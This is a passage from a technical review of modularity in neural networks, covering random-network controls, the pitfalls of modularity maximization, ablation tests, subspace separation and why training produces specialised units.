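Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, compared trained and random versions of two transformers, the image classifier ViT and the language model Mistral 7B. For each class of image or kind of text, they selected neurons by comparing each neuron's average activation on those inputs with its average on a broad mixture of inputs. They then measured how much the selections overlapped.

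The pattern of overlaps looked similar in the trained and random models. Training mostly reduced the most extreme overlaps, but it also increased the overlap between some related classes that had shared few neurons before, such as the two classes of vehicles. Pochinkov and colleagues see the similarity as evidence for a weak form of the "lottery ticket hypothesis", the idea that a random network already contains useful parts. A simpler explanation is that medical texts, for example, share many words, so they have similar effects on any network. The experiment used only one random version of each model, and the researchers report a "definite correlation" between the overlaps without giving a coefficient, so it's hard to say how much of the pattern was there before training.

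*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives clearer numbers. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had run many tests without correcting for the number of tests.

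The paper applies the same idea to probes. A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activity. The researchers trained probes on language models and on 100 random versions of each:

| Property | Model | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Much better in every layer | Not reliably better in any layer |
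| Part of speech of each word | BERT | Better, especially in the middle layers | Better only in the middle layers |
| Location of a named place | Pythia-160M | Much better, even before the first block | Better in the last layers |

A random network can do this well because it still responds differently to each word. If "awful" always produces one pattern of activity and "wonderful" another, a probe can learn which pattern goes with which kind of review, even if the network has learned nothing about reviews.

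*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to describe a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. The researchers applied them to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, had a language model explain what each pattern responds to, and tested how well the explanations predicted the pattern's activity. In the larger models, the scores were similar whether the weights were trained or random. The scores fell to about chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared.

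So the autoencoders mainly depended on each word having a consistent effect. But in random models, a pattern usually responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained models, patterns in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. This suggests that a better test for a group that seems to follow a subject is to check whether it responds to the subject across many different words, and whether this breadth increases with depth.

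In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary trained language models but kept part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 compared with 0.90 for how well explanations fit, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for making targeted changes to a model's answers. A method can also describe activity fairly accurately and still divide it up wrongly. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of the four standard designs reproduced 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the features.

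The effect of training depends a lot on the measure. Prince and colleagues' untrained vision network had a fair number of units that preferred one kind of picture, but Zhang and colleagues found hardly any groups specialised for language tasks in an untrained T5. Because random networks may reproduce some results but not others, studies need to include them as a control.

### Weaknesses of modularity maximization

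A high modularity score (Q) isn't evidence of real groups either. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, consider 200 points in which each pair has a 2% chance of a link. If one divides the points at random into seven equal groups, each group contains about 8 links. But there are so many possible partitions that one can typically find seven groups with about 36 links each. The network has about 400 links in total, so

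Q ≈ (7 × 36)/400 − 1/7 ≈ 0.49

Fortunato and Barthélemy write in *Resolution limit in community detection* that a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 usually indicates real modules, but warn that random networks can also score very highly. The remedy is to compare Q with the best score from random networks of the same kind, not with zero.

In a correlation matrix, every pair of units has a link, but short recordings create a similar problem. MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, use a standard result about N independent units recorded T times. With unlimited data, every eigenvalue of their correlation matrix would be 1. With limited data, and when T is larger than N, the largest eigenvalue is about

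λ_max = (1 + √(N/T))²

For 100 unrelated units and 400 independent recordings, the largest eigenvalue expected by chance is 2.25. An eigenvalue measures how much of the variation follows one shared pattern, so a pattern can seem to account for more than two units' worth of variation even when the units have nothing in common. The problem is worse in recurrent networks, because successive time steps resemble each other, so 400 steps contain less information than 400 independent recordings.

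MacMahon and Garlaschelli also explain why the usual chance model doesn't suit correlations. If one keeps the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix, the chance term works out as

k_i k_j / 2m = Corr(h_i, h_total) × Corr(h_j, h_total)

where h_total is the summed activity of all the units, after giving each one the same variance. But if units were really independent, the expected correlation between two of them would be zero.

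The error has little effect when groups are equal in size, because it is then about the same for every pair. Suppose instead that the groups have 80, 10 and 10 units, with perfect correlations within groups and none between them. Under the model, the expected correlation is then 0.97 for pairs in the large group and only 0.015 for pairs in the same small group. Subtracting these from a perfect correlation of 1 leaves 0.03 in the large group and 0.985 in a small one, so even a little noise could make the algorithm split the large group. The paper warns that chance models with separate terms for positive and negative links have similar limitations. Tanner and colleagues used a model of this kind.

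MacMahon and Garlaschelli's remedy is to remove the part of the correlations that noise could explain, along with any variation that all the units share. The result still depends on the choice of chance model. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) found that groups were significant under one model even in matrices that preserved only each unit's total correlation. Under another model, no groups were significant in any of five real datasets.

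The grouping with the highest Q can also hide small groups, a problem called the resolution limit. In Fortunato and Barthélemy's example, 30 groups of five fully connected points form a ring, with a single link between neighboring groups. Keeping the groups separate gives a Q of 0.876, but merging them in pairs gives 0.888. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) shows that an adjustable resolution doesn't solve this in practice, because maximizing Q also tends to break up large groups and no setting seems to avoid both errors.

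The resolution limit may be less of a problem for correlation matrices. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) shows that it can disappear when every group has weak links to every other group. But in such networks, many partitions tend to score almost equally well. Merging two of k similar-sized groups lowers Q by at most 2/k². With 20 groups, the drop is at most 0.005, and there are at least 2¹⁹ ways to merge groups. In three networks of chemical reactions in bacteria, high-scoring partitions differed even in their largest groups.

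The layers studied here usually have only four to six modules. With six modules, a merger can lower Q by as much as 0.056, and there are between 32 and 203 ways to combine the groups, so near-ties should be less common. One partition is still not enough, and *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) recommends using several algorithms and focusing on what they agree on. *The hidden structure of innovation networks* (2026) compares modularity maximization with inferential methods, which fit a statistical model of how groups produce links.

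Random disagreement between partitions usually weakens a match, because it makes partitions from the same task less alike. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can create a match. If an algorithm tends to split large groups, and the inputs in one task make more units vary together than the inputs in another, the partitions will differ reliably between the tasks. We could then identify the task from the boundaries even if they didn't separate anything real, and repeated runs would produce the same boundaries.

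### Control tasks and unused information

Research on probes uses another kind of control, the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. Each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. If a probe predicted parts of speech with 97% accuracy and the random labels with 90%, its selectivity, the difference between the two, would be only 7 percentage points, and much of its success might come from memorising words.

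A control task tests the same trained network for a different property, rather than testing an untrained network for the same one. For partitions, researchers could divide images of sevens into those with thick lines and those with thin lines. Classifying digits doesn't require treating these as separate classes, but their pixels differ. If the partition revealed the thickness as reliably as it reveals the digit, there would be little reason to think that the groups reflect digits in particular.

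Even information that passes these tests may have no effect on what the network does. Suppose the three-unit network outputs only h₁. Units 2 and 3 then don't affect the output, but the partition still reveals which input is varying, because that determines whether unit 1 groups with unit 2 or unit 3. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts a 2021 finding by Ravichander and colleagues that probes detect what a network encodes, which isn't necessarily what it uses. One response is amnesic probing, which removes the information from the activity and checks whether the network's behaviour changes.

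Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, measured this gap in a small network that had learned facts about 350 animals. Its 36 tasks were to name different kinds of feature, such as an animal's category. One layer represented the current task, and the researchers tested every combination of its units being on or off. They weighted each combination by how well the network performed. If p is the weighted share of combinations in which a unit is on, the unit's importance is

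1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when p is 0.5, which means the unit makes no difference to performance. It is about 0.86 when p is 0.98, and 1 when the unit always has to be on or always has to be off.

A unit's importance correlated with its activation at 0.66, but many highly active units had little importance. Summed over the whole layer, the two measures correlated at 0.92. Activation was therefore a good guide to how many units a task relies on but a worse guide to which ones, and a claim about groups depends on which ones. The network was very small and had a separate layer for the task, so these numbers may not apply to other designs.

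### What the usual safeguards can rule out

Ablation is the natural way to test for most of these problems. If the task can be identified from a group's activity but removing the group changes nothing, the network evidently doesn't need it. When removal harms only one task, the result can't be explained by saying that the analysis merely detected different inputs.

Removing a group of units can harm recognition of one class the most even if training didn't make those units specialise. For example, one could freeze a digit classifier's hidden layer at its random initial weights and train only the output layer. The network would still learn to recognise many digits. Some hidden units would by chance respond more to sevens than to other digits, and the network would use them, so removing them could harm recognition of sevens the most. Running the same ablations on this network would show how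 much selectivity can appear without training the hidden layer.

A group's name can also be misleading. When Pochinkov and colleagues removed the neurons in Mistral that they had selected for philosophy papers, accuracy on European Parliament proceedings fell to 44% of its original level. It fell only to 78% when they removed the neurons selected for the proceedings themselves. Someone who tested only philosophy papers might have called the first set "philosophy neurons".

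An ablation with no effect is also hard to interpret, because the network may have a backup for the removed group. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem "overdetermination". Removing groups in pairs can reveal some of these backups.

Random groups show how much damage to expect from removing any units at all. They should match the real group in size and layer, but also in average activity and in the size of their outgoing weights, since removing very active units tends to do more damage. If B random groups provide the comparison, the p-value is

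p = (1 + number of random groups with an effect at least as large) / (B + 1)

Comparing a group with 20 random groups can't give a p-value below 0.048, and comparing it with 100 can't give one below 0.0099. Testing six groups on ten tasks involves 60 comparisons, so about three would fall below 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 60, and reaching that threshold takes at least 1,199 random groups, which requires little compute in a small network.

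Testing on new inputs helps rule out groups that fit accidents of the original sample. But if the new inputs have the same statistics as the old ones, the test can't rule out groups that only reflect correlations in the inputs. That requires inputs that look different but have the same correct answer, such as sevens in another part of the image.

### A protocol for a sound test

These checks fit into one experiment:

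1. Choose the division of the task and the measure of success before looking at any groups.
2. Train at least 20 networks from different random weights. Count each network as one observation.
3. Use separate inputs for finding the groups, for identifying the task and for ablation. Present the same stimuli in every task if possible. Otherwise, include inputs that look different but require the same answer.
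4. Find the groups with at least two methods, and run each one several times. Check that the methods recover groups planted in artificial data, and that the groups score no better than chance when each unit's activity is shuffled separately.
5. Use the partition alone to guess the task on new trials, and report the accuracy. Repeat this with a control division, such as thick and thin sevens, and with correlations between the raw inputs.
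6. Repeat step 5 in untrained networks. Use both the original starting weights and random weights of the same size as the trained ones, because Heap and colleagues found that the second kind behaves more like a trained model.
7. Remove each group and test every task. Compare the damage with that from matched random groups and from groups in networks where only the output layer was trained. Use more than one kind of ablation.

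The results of steps 5 to 7 support different conclusions:

| Task identified from groups in trained networks? | In untrained networks? | Selective damage beyond both controls? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Equally well | No | The inputs alone could explain the match |
| Yes | Much less well | No | Training contributes to the match, but the network may not use the groups |
| Yes | Either | Yes | The groups have different functions, and training helped to create them |
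| No | Either | Yes | The groups have different functions, but their membership doesn't change with the task |

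## Does the absence of specialised units mean that tasks are not separated?

No, because two tasks can use different directions of a layer's activity even if every unit takes part in both. In that case, no partition of the units will separate the tasks. Saha and colleagues found such directions in tanh networks, which mostly lack groups of specialised units. But a search over directions has much more freedom than a search over groups of units, and a direction isn't a removable part of the network, so whether it should count as a module is debatable.

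### Mixed selectivity

A unit has mixed selectivity if its activity depends on a combination of variables, such as the stimulus and the rule. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Rigotti and colleagues introduced the term in 2013 for neurons in the prefrontal cortex of the brain. Mixed selectivity doesn't require learning. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes a network of 1,000 units whose recurrent weights stay at fixed random values, and 99.9% of its units had mixed selectivity. (This counts every statistically significant interaction between two task variables, so some of the effects may have been small.)

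Units can mix variables additively or nonlinearly. Suppose a and b are each either 0 or 1. A unit with the activity a + b mixes them additively, while a unit with the activity ab mixes them nonlinearly, because a affects it only when b is 1. If the output should be 1 when exactly one of the variables is 1, a + b − 2ab gives the right answer, but no weighted sum of a, b and a + b does. According to *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, nonlinear mixing helps because it spreads the activity over more dimensions, which lets a simple readout make more distinctions. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, show that it can also help unreliable neurons transmit information reliably. Mixed units are therefore not a sign that a network is badly organised.

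Additive mixing is the simpler case, because a change of axes can undo it.

### Rotating a layer

Suppose unit 1 varies only in task A and unit 2 only in task B, each with a variance of 1. Turning the axes by 45° gives two new units:

g₁ = (h₁ − h₂) / √2
g₂ = (h₁ + h₂) / √2

| | Original units | New units |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in task A | (a, 0) | (0.71a, 0.71a) |
| Activity in task B | (0, b) | (−0.71b, 0.71b) |
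| Task variance in A | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Task variance in B | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Fractional task variance | +1 and −1 | 0 and 0 |

By the usual measure, the units have gone from completely specialised to not specialised at all. But the next layer can still recover h₁ as (g₁ + g₂)/√2 and h₂ as (g₂ − g₁)/√2, so the network has lost no information. The two tasks still occupy separate subspaces. In task A, the new units rise and fall together, and in task B, one rises as the other falls, so the activity for the two tasks lies along perpendicular lines.

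Ablating units would miss this. If g₁ is zero during task A, the next layer recovers a/2 for h₁ and also a/2 for h₂, which should be zero. The same happens with b in task B, so the damage is equal. Removing a *direction* gives a different result. Let v = (0.71, 0.71) be the direction that task A uses, and subtract the part of the activity that lies along it:

g′ = g − (g · v) v

Removing one direction leaves nothing in task A but doesn't change task B, because g · v is zero there. Removing the other direction does the reverse, so this is a perfect double dissociation.

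### When the unit axes are special

In a layer without an activation function, one can rotate the activity and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, so the choice of axes is arbitrary. This stops working if each unit's sum passes through a function such as ReLU. In task B, the first new unit's value should be −0.71b. If b is positive, ReLU turns this into zero, which has the same effect as ablating the unit.

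*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested whether training responds to these special axes. The networks compressed and reconstructed small images, and their activation functions acted along chosen directions instead of along the units. Bird measured how many activity patterns lay close to each direction. After training, the patterns clustered around the activation function's directions, not around the unit axes. In the main example, they did not cluster before training.

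That example used tanh, so tanh can make axes special too. Yet tasks line up with units much less in tanh networks. One possible reason is that tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a layer with weak activity can rotate nearly freely. Softplus, in contrast, curves most strongly at zero.

A transformer's residual stream has no activation function of its own. After simplifying the normalisation step of a trained model with 200 million parameters, Anthropic researchers rotated its residual stream, and the model's performance hardly changed. Yet in a typical layer of a similar model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes had extreme values, which wouldn't happen if the axes were arbitrary.

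The researchers mainly suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales each weight's update by the typical size of its gradient. The first step depends only on the signs of the gradient's components, so a gradient of (3, 1) produces a step in the direction (1, 1). If the axes are turned by 45°, the same gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). The step is again (1, 1), but in the original axes that is (1.41, 0). Ordinary gradient descent would move along (3, 1) in both cases.

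Later experiments support this explanation. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a language model with 12 million parameters had no special residual coordinates when it was trained with gradient descent instead of Adam. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that differed only by rotations inside their attention heads. Each pair stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training their combined attention weights differed by 56%.

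Muon, a newer algorithm, doesn't depend on the axes in this way, although developers usually still use Adam for some of the weights. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), developers used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter language model. So a residual coordinate may be more special in one language model than in another. Neurons in the feed-forward blocks, such as those Han and colleagues studied, do pass through an activation function, so there is more reason to study them individually.

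### Three nested tests

Saha and colleagues look for a matrix Q that turns a layer's activity h into a new list, z = Qh. They divide z into a block for task A, a block for task B and a residual block for everything else. The three tests differ in what Q may do:

1. **Permutation:** Q only changes the order of the units, so each block is a set of units.
2. **Rotation:** Q may turn the axes, so each block is a subspace, and the subspaces are perpendicular.
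3. **Bounded linear map:** Q may also stretch and shear the activity, up to a limit, so the subspaces don't have to be perpendicular.

To see what the third test adds, suppose task A uses the direction (1, 0) and task B uses (0.6, 0.8). Removing everything along (1, 0) would also remove part of task B's activity. But we can write any activity as p(1, 0) + q(0.6, 0.8) and set only p to zero, which leaves task B intact.

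Without the limit on stretching, any two different directions would count as separable. The condition number of Q is its largest stretch divided by its smallest. To make two directions at an angle θ perpendicular, Q needs a condition number of at least cot(θ/2). That is 2 for the directions in the example, which are 53° apart, and about 11 for directions only 10° apart.

For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train Q together with two simple readouts, one for each task. Each readout has to produce the right answers for its task from that task's block alone. They start the search from units ranked by fractional task variance, and the search for a linear map starts from the best rotation. During training, they save the version of Q that seems to separate the tasks best.

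They then run the network on 500 new trials per task. At every time step, they convert the activity to z, set one block to zero, convert the result back and let the network continue. The double-dissociation index (DDI) summarises the damage:

DDI = max(min(s_A, s_B) − max(c_A, c_B), 0)

Here s_A and s_B are the drops in accuracy on each task when its own block is missing (the intended drops), and c_A and c_B are the drops when the other task's block is missing (the unintended drops). The DDI is the smaller intended drop minus the larger unintended drop, so a large effect on only one task can't produce a high score. For example, if the intended drops are 0.5 and 0.6 and the unintended drops are 0.04 and 0.1, the DDI is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

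### Separate subspaces in tanh networks

These are the scores for Anti and DM1 (the decision on modality 1):

| What defines the blocks | DDI with softplus | DDI with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Units chosen by a learned permutation | 0.59–0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, units barely separated the tasks, but subspaces separated them clearly. This matches the pattern in the 45° example, though less perfectly. It also agrees with Driscoll and colleagues' suggestion that tanh networks have a functional organisation that doesn't align with units.

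The scores for linear maps are somewhat inflated because they are the best from all the subspace sizes and stretching limits that Saha and colleagues tried. Every rotation is also a permitted linear map, so the best linear map should never score lower than the best rotation. In the softplus network it scored 0.03 lower, so the search doesn't always find the best answer. For the same reason, the tanh network may have better groups of units than the ones that scored 0.08.

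Anti and DM1 have little in common. Saha and colleagues also tried to separate DM1 from its delayed version and from context task 1. The best linear maps scored at most 0.052 with softplus and 0.002 with tanh. Such low scores make sense if these pairs use the same activity to compare stimuli, since removing that activity would harm both tasks. Subspaces, like groups of units, therefore seem to correspond more to shared operations than to individual tasks.

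Another experiment used ten tanh networks that received evidence about motion and colour at the same time and had to judge whichever one the context signal specified. Neither groups of units nor rotations separated the two judgements, but linear maps with 15 directions per block had an average DDI of 0.28. This is a better result than it may seem, because the networks were right about 87% of the time and guessing would give 50%, so even reducing a judgement to guesswork without any side effects would give a score of only about 0.37.

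However, the separation was only partial. Removing the *residual* block lowered accuracy on both judgements to about 72%, so both also depended on activity outside their own subspaces.

### Content and style, syntax and meaning

For image models, Saha and colleagues trained Q on photographs redrawn in the styles of different paintings. The content block had to give similar values for the same scene in different styles, and the style block had to give similar values for different scenes in the same style. The test set combined 100 new scenes with 100 new styles.

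They then found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. The style ratio in the table is the share of neighbours in the style subspace that have the same style as the image, divided by that share in the content subspace. The content ratio is the equivalent for scenes. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The model is Swin-Base, a transformer for images.

| What defines the blocks | Style ratio | Content ratio |
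|---|---|---|
| Sets of units | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Bounded linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the other image models gave similar results, but the ResNets did not. In ResNet-18, even a linear map reached only 1.1 for style and 1.2 for content.

For language models, the two blocks had to capture syntax and meaning. In the syntax test, the model's activity for a sentence had to pick out one sentence with the same grammatical structure from among 70 paraphrases. In the meaning test, it had to pick out one paraphrase from among 70 sentences with the same structure. Each score is the advantage of the intended subspace over the other one:

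score = (correct in intended subspace − correct in other subspace) / correct in intended subspace

| Model | Sets of units: syntax, meaning | Rotation: syntax, meaning | Linear map: syntax, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.17, 0.04 | 0.95, 0.56 | 0.98, 0.80 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.33, 0.16 | 0.85, 0.67 | 0.94, 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.85, 0.48 | 0.95, 0.79 |

A syntax score of 0.94 means that the meaning subspace found the matching structure only 6% as often as the syntax subspace did.

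The language results don't conflict with the separate neurons that Han and colleagues found. Saha and colleagues used the output of a whole layer, averaged over all the tokens in a sentence, so their "units" are not neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Separating syntax from meaning is also different from separating language from reasoning.

A bigger limitation is that retrieval shows what information a subspace contains, but not whether the model uses it. For example, in the motion and colour networks, one direction predicted the strength of the motion quite well (R² = 0.77) and another did the same for colour (0.76), but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues did not remove the subspaces they found in image and language models, though they suggest doing so as a next step.

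Some of the language results may also reflect shared words. Saha and colleagues point out that paraphrases often have many words in common. They consider the syntax result more striking because sentences with the same structure rarely had the same token in the same position. But their examples, including one about whales breathing "through blowholes" and one about dolphins navigating "through echoes", repeat small words like "through", "their" and "when", so a subspace could match them by those words without representing much grammar.

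The subspaces also predicted brain scans differently, although Saha and colleagues had not fitted Q to any brain data. The style subspace was better at predicting scans of early visual areas, and the content subspace was better for areas that recognise objects. So the division between content and style probably isn't just a product of the fitting, but this result doesn't show that the image models depend on that division.

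### Could the search create the separation?

A layer of 256 units has a finite number of partitions, but a rotation of it has 32,640 adjustable angles. With this much freedom, a search could find separate subspaces that fit only accidents of the data. Saha and colleagues report several controls:

| Control | Where they used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New trials, images or sentences | All three kinds of network | The separation remained |
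| Random maps with the same amount of stretching | Motion and colour networks | DDI of 0.001, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps |
| Maps trained on shuffled answers | Motion and colour networks | DDI of 0.010 |
| Maps trained on shuffled labels | Swin-Base | Ratios close to 1 |
| Separating a digit image's exact content from which digit it shows | Swin-Base | No double dissociation |

These are good reasons to think the method can't separate just anything. The digit test is especially useful because anything that identifies the exact content also identifies the digit, so a method that separated the two would be wrong. The random maps are a weaker test, since a few random directions out of 256 miss most of the activity.

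Saha and colleagues did not run the shuffled controls on Anti and DM1, the pair behind the main result for tanh. The same search failed on more closely related pairs in the same networks, which partly makes up for the missing controls by showing that the search can fail.

They also don't report an untrained control, which matters most for the image and language models. Shuffled labels show that Q can't separate arbitrary categories, but images really do differ in style and content, and random weights could partly preserve those differences. Fitting Q to an untrained Swin-Base, or directly to the pixels, would test this.

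For the recurrent networks, the equivalent control would be to repeat the ablations after training only the output weights.

A claim about separate subspaces should always include the condition number, which measures how unevenly the map stretches the space. In some settings for Swin-Base, it was around 10,000, enough to separate directions about a hundredth of a degree apart. Saha and colleagues found separation over a wide range of condition numbers, so their result doesn't depend on such extreme maps.

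### What is lost without sets of units

Tanner and colleagues argue that separate parts need a physical boundary, because otherwise one can't remove a part to see what it does. Every unit contributes to every principal component, so in their view, removing one component means removing all the units and therefore all the other components. They call descriptions of this kind "causally opaque".

The 45° example shows that the argument is too strong. Removing task A's direction changes both units' activity, but only along that direction, and leaves task B's activity exactly the same. Saha and colleagues perform this kind of ablation in trained networks. Researchers can therefore test a subspace causally in an artificial network, where they can change every activation.

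But Tanner and colleagues are right that a set of units has practical advantages. Deleting 50 units makes a layer smaller, while removing 50 directions generally leaves all the units in place. Surgery or injury can damage a group of neighbouring brain cells but can't cut out a direction. Units with one function also need fewer connections, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge, because other parts of the system can connect to just those units.

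An activation function also makes it harder to treat a subspace as an independent part. It acts on each unit separately, so activity that starts in one subspace can move into another at the next time step. A subspace can be important for a task even if its interactions with other parts are not as weak as Simon had in mind.

Finally, a partition covers all the units and can describe any number of tasks, while Saha and colleagues separate two functions at a time. Eleven tasks make 55 pairs, and the subspace that separates Anti from DM1 may not separate Anti from another task. Researchers must also specify the two functions before the search, so it can only test a division they already have in mind, whereas modularity maximization can find new ones.

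## What makes training produce groups that follow the tasks?

Training is most likely to give units separate roles when activations can't be negative, large activations are penalized, and the variables the network represents can reach their extremes in any combination. Penalties that remove unnecessary weights also help. Dividing the network's connections into separate parts helps much less, because each part can still contribute to every task.

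### The energy cost of mixing

The most exact account comes from Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*. They studied a linear autoencoder, a simple network that converts a list of variables s into activations z and then has to recover s from z:

z = W_in s + b_in
s = W_out z + b_out
z ≥ 0

Many networks can do this perfectly. Dorrell and colleagues looked for the one that minimizes the average sum of squared activations plus λ times the sum of squared weights. They call a network modular if each unit depends on at most one variable.

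The ban on negative activations matters because a unit that follows a variable below zero needs a constant to lift it, and a larger constant means more activity. Take two variables, and compare units that each follow one of them with units turned by 45°, as in the earlier example of rotation:

Separate: s₁ + c and s₂ + c
Mixed: (s₁ + s₂)/√2 + d and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 + d

The squared weights add up to the same total in both cases, so only the activity differs. Each constant should be just large enough to prevent negative activations. Two small datasets each have four equally common points. One, the square, contains (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (−1,−1). The other, the diamond, contains (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1).

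| Data | c | Activity cost of separate units | d | Activity cost of mixed units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 4 | 1.41 | 6 |
| Diamond | 1 | 3 | 0.71 | 2 |

A mixed unit needs a large constant in the square because both variables can be at their lowest at the same time. This never happens in the diamond, so a small constant is enough there. The variables are uncorrelated in both datasets, so we couldn't have used their correlation to predict which kind of unit is more efficient.

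The general condition covers any number of variables. First subtract each variable's average, and flip its sign if its lowest value is further from zero than its highest. Separate units are then optimal exactly when every way of mixing the variables, with weights w, satisfies

(min w·s)² + Σ w_j w_k ⟨s_j s_k⟩ > Σ (w_j min s_j)²

Here min is the lowest value in the data, ⟨ ⟩ is an average over the data, and the first sum runs over all pairs of different variables. For w = (1, 1), the condition becomes 4 > 2 for the square, which is true, and 1 > 2 for the diamond, which is false. If the condition fails for even one w, the network with the lowest total penalty contains mixed units. λ doesn't appear in the condition, so the balance between the two penalties doesn't affect whether it holds.

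If the data include every corner, as the square does, separate units are always optimal, even when the variables are correlated. Suppose (1,1) and (−1,−1) each make up 40% of the data and the other two corners make up 10% each. The correlation is then 0.6, but the condition still holds for w = (1, −1), since 2.8 > 2.

### Removing the corners

Dorrell and colleagues also tested the idea in networks with ReLU, since real networks are not linear autoencoders. One network took an 81-pixel image with a single pixel switched on and was trained to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and where it was within that region. With penalties on activity and weights, the 25 hidden units split into two groups, one for the region and one for the position within it.

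The researchers then left some combinations of region and position out of the training data. Leaving out a single combination in one corner didn't mix the units, but leaving out more of that corner did. Leaving out combinations along the diagonals had little effect. Repeating some combinations mixed the units less than leaving out a corner did, though both made the two variables equally dependent.

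Recurrent networks followed the same pattern when trained to produce two waves at once. If one wave's frequency was an exact multiple of the other's, some combinations of values never occurred, and units represented both waves. If the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, every combination eventually occurred, and each wave had its own units. Ratios such as 3:2 also gave separate units, although the researchers could prove this only in special cases.

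In another experiment, a linear recurrent network moved around small rooms and output both its position and its displacement from a reward. When every room had its reward in one of two fixed places, individual units mixed the two variables. When rewards were placed randomly in some of the rooms, separate units encoded them, although the variables were still correlated. Dorrell and colleagues use this result to explain why two experiments on the brain's position cells, which differed in how they placed rewards, gave opposite results.

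Because the theory assumes that the network recovers the variables perfectly, it gives rare cases too much influence. When one extreme combination of the variables made up only 1% of the data and the penalty for errors was fairly weak, the network with the lowest total loss ignored that combination and mixed the variables. In practice, extreme combinations have to be common enough to matter for accuracy.

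The researchers also show that a unit can seem to respond to several variables when it follows only one. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit followed a single object. When they left the third object out of the analysis, the units that followed it seemed to respond to both of the others. Some mixed selectivity could therefore come from a variable that nobody measured.

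### Does this explain the effect of the activation function?

The choice of activation function partly explains whether groups follow the tasks. Softplus and ReLU units can't be negative, while tanh units can. When activations can be negative, no constants are needed to keep them above zero, and in the square example the separate and mixed units both have an activity cost of 2. Rotating the activations never changes the sum of their squares, so the energy cost doesn't favour lining variables up with units. This fits the weak specialisation in tanh networks and the separate subspaces that Saha and colleagues found there.

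Rectified tanh doesn't fit this explanation as well. Its output is never negative either, but in the sweep of 256 networks it produced about as few clusters as ordinary tanh. Dorrell and colleagues seem to have removed ReLU and the energy cost together, so their comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

A bigger gap is that the theory is about variables, while most experiments on recurrent networks are about tasks. If a network does one task at a time, and each task has its own variable, then each variable is zero while the other is in use. This is the diamond case, where mixed units are more efficient, so the theory, taken literally, predicts that such a network should not have separate units for the two tasks.

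The rule input changes this calculation because it can switch off the unit for the idle task. The active unit then uses an energy of 2 and the idle one uses none, so separate units use 2 in total, the same as mixed ones. Separate units are no longer at a disadvantage, though energy use alone doesn't favor either kind.

This switching may be another reason why activation functions matter. *Functional Modularity in Mind and Machine* points out that ReLU networks can turn off whole regions of a hidden layer. A ReLU unit that is off uses no energy, and small changes in its inputs don't affect its output. A tanh unit is this insensitive to its inputs only when its activation is close to 1 or −1, where it uses the most energy. Consistent with this explanation, the rule inputs in the 20-task network silenced the group for the other context task. But rectified tanh can also switch off at zero, so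 its behaviour remains unexplained.

*Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* reports that the starting point also matters, since single units specialised only if the network started from a particular arrangement of activity patterns. Networks that started from other arrangements showed specialisation only at the level of the population, or no clear structure. Networks with either kind of specialisation learned new tasks quickly, so fast learning isn't a reason to expect specialised units in particular.

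### Sparsity penalties

An L1 penalty depends on the absolute values of the weights, so it can favour separate units even without an energy cost. In the 45° example, the two separate units have one input weight of 1 each, for a total of 2. The two mixed units have two weights of 0.71 each, for a total of 2.83. The squared weights add up to 2 in both cases, so an L2 penalty is the same for both arrangements.

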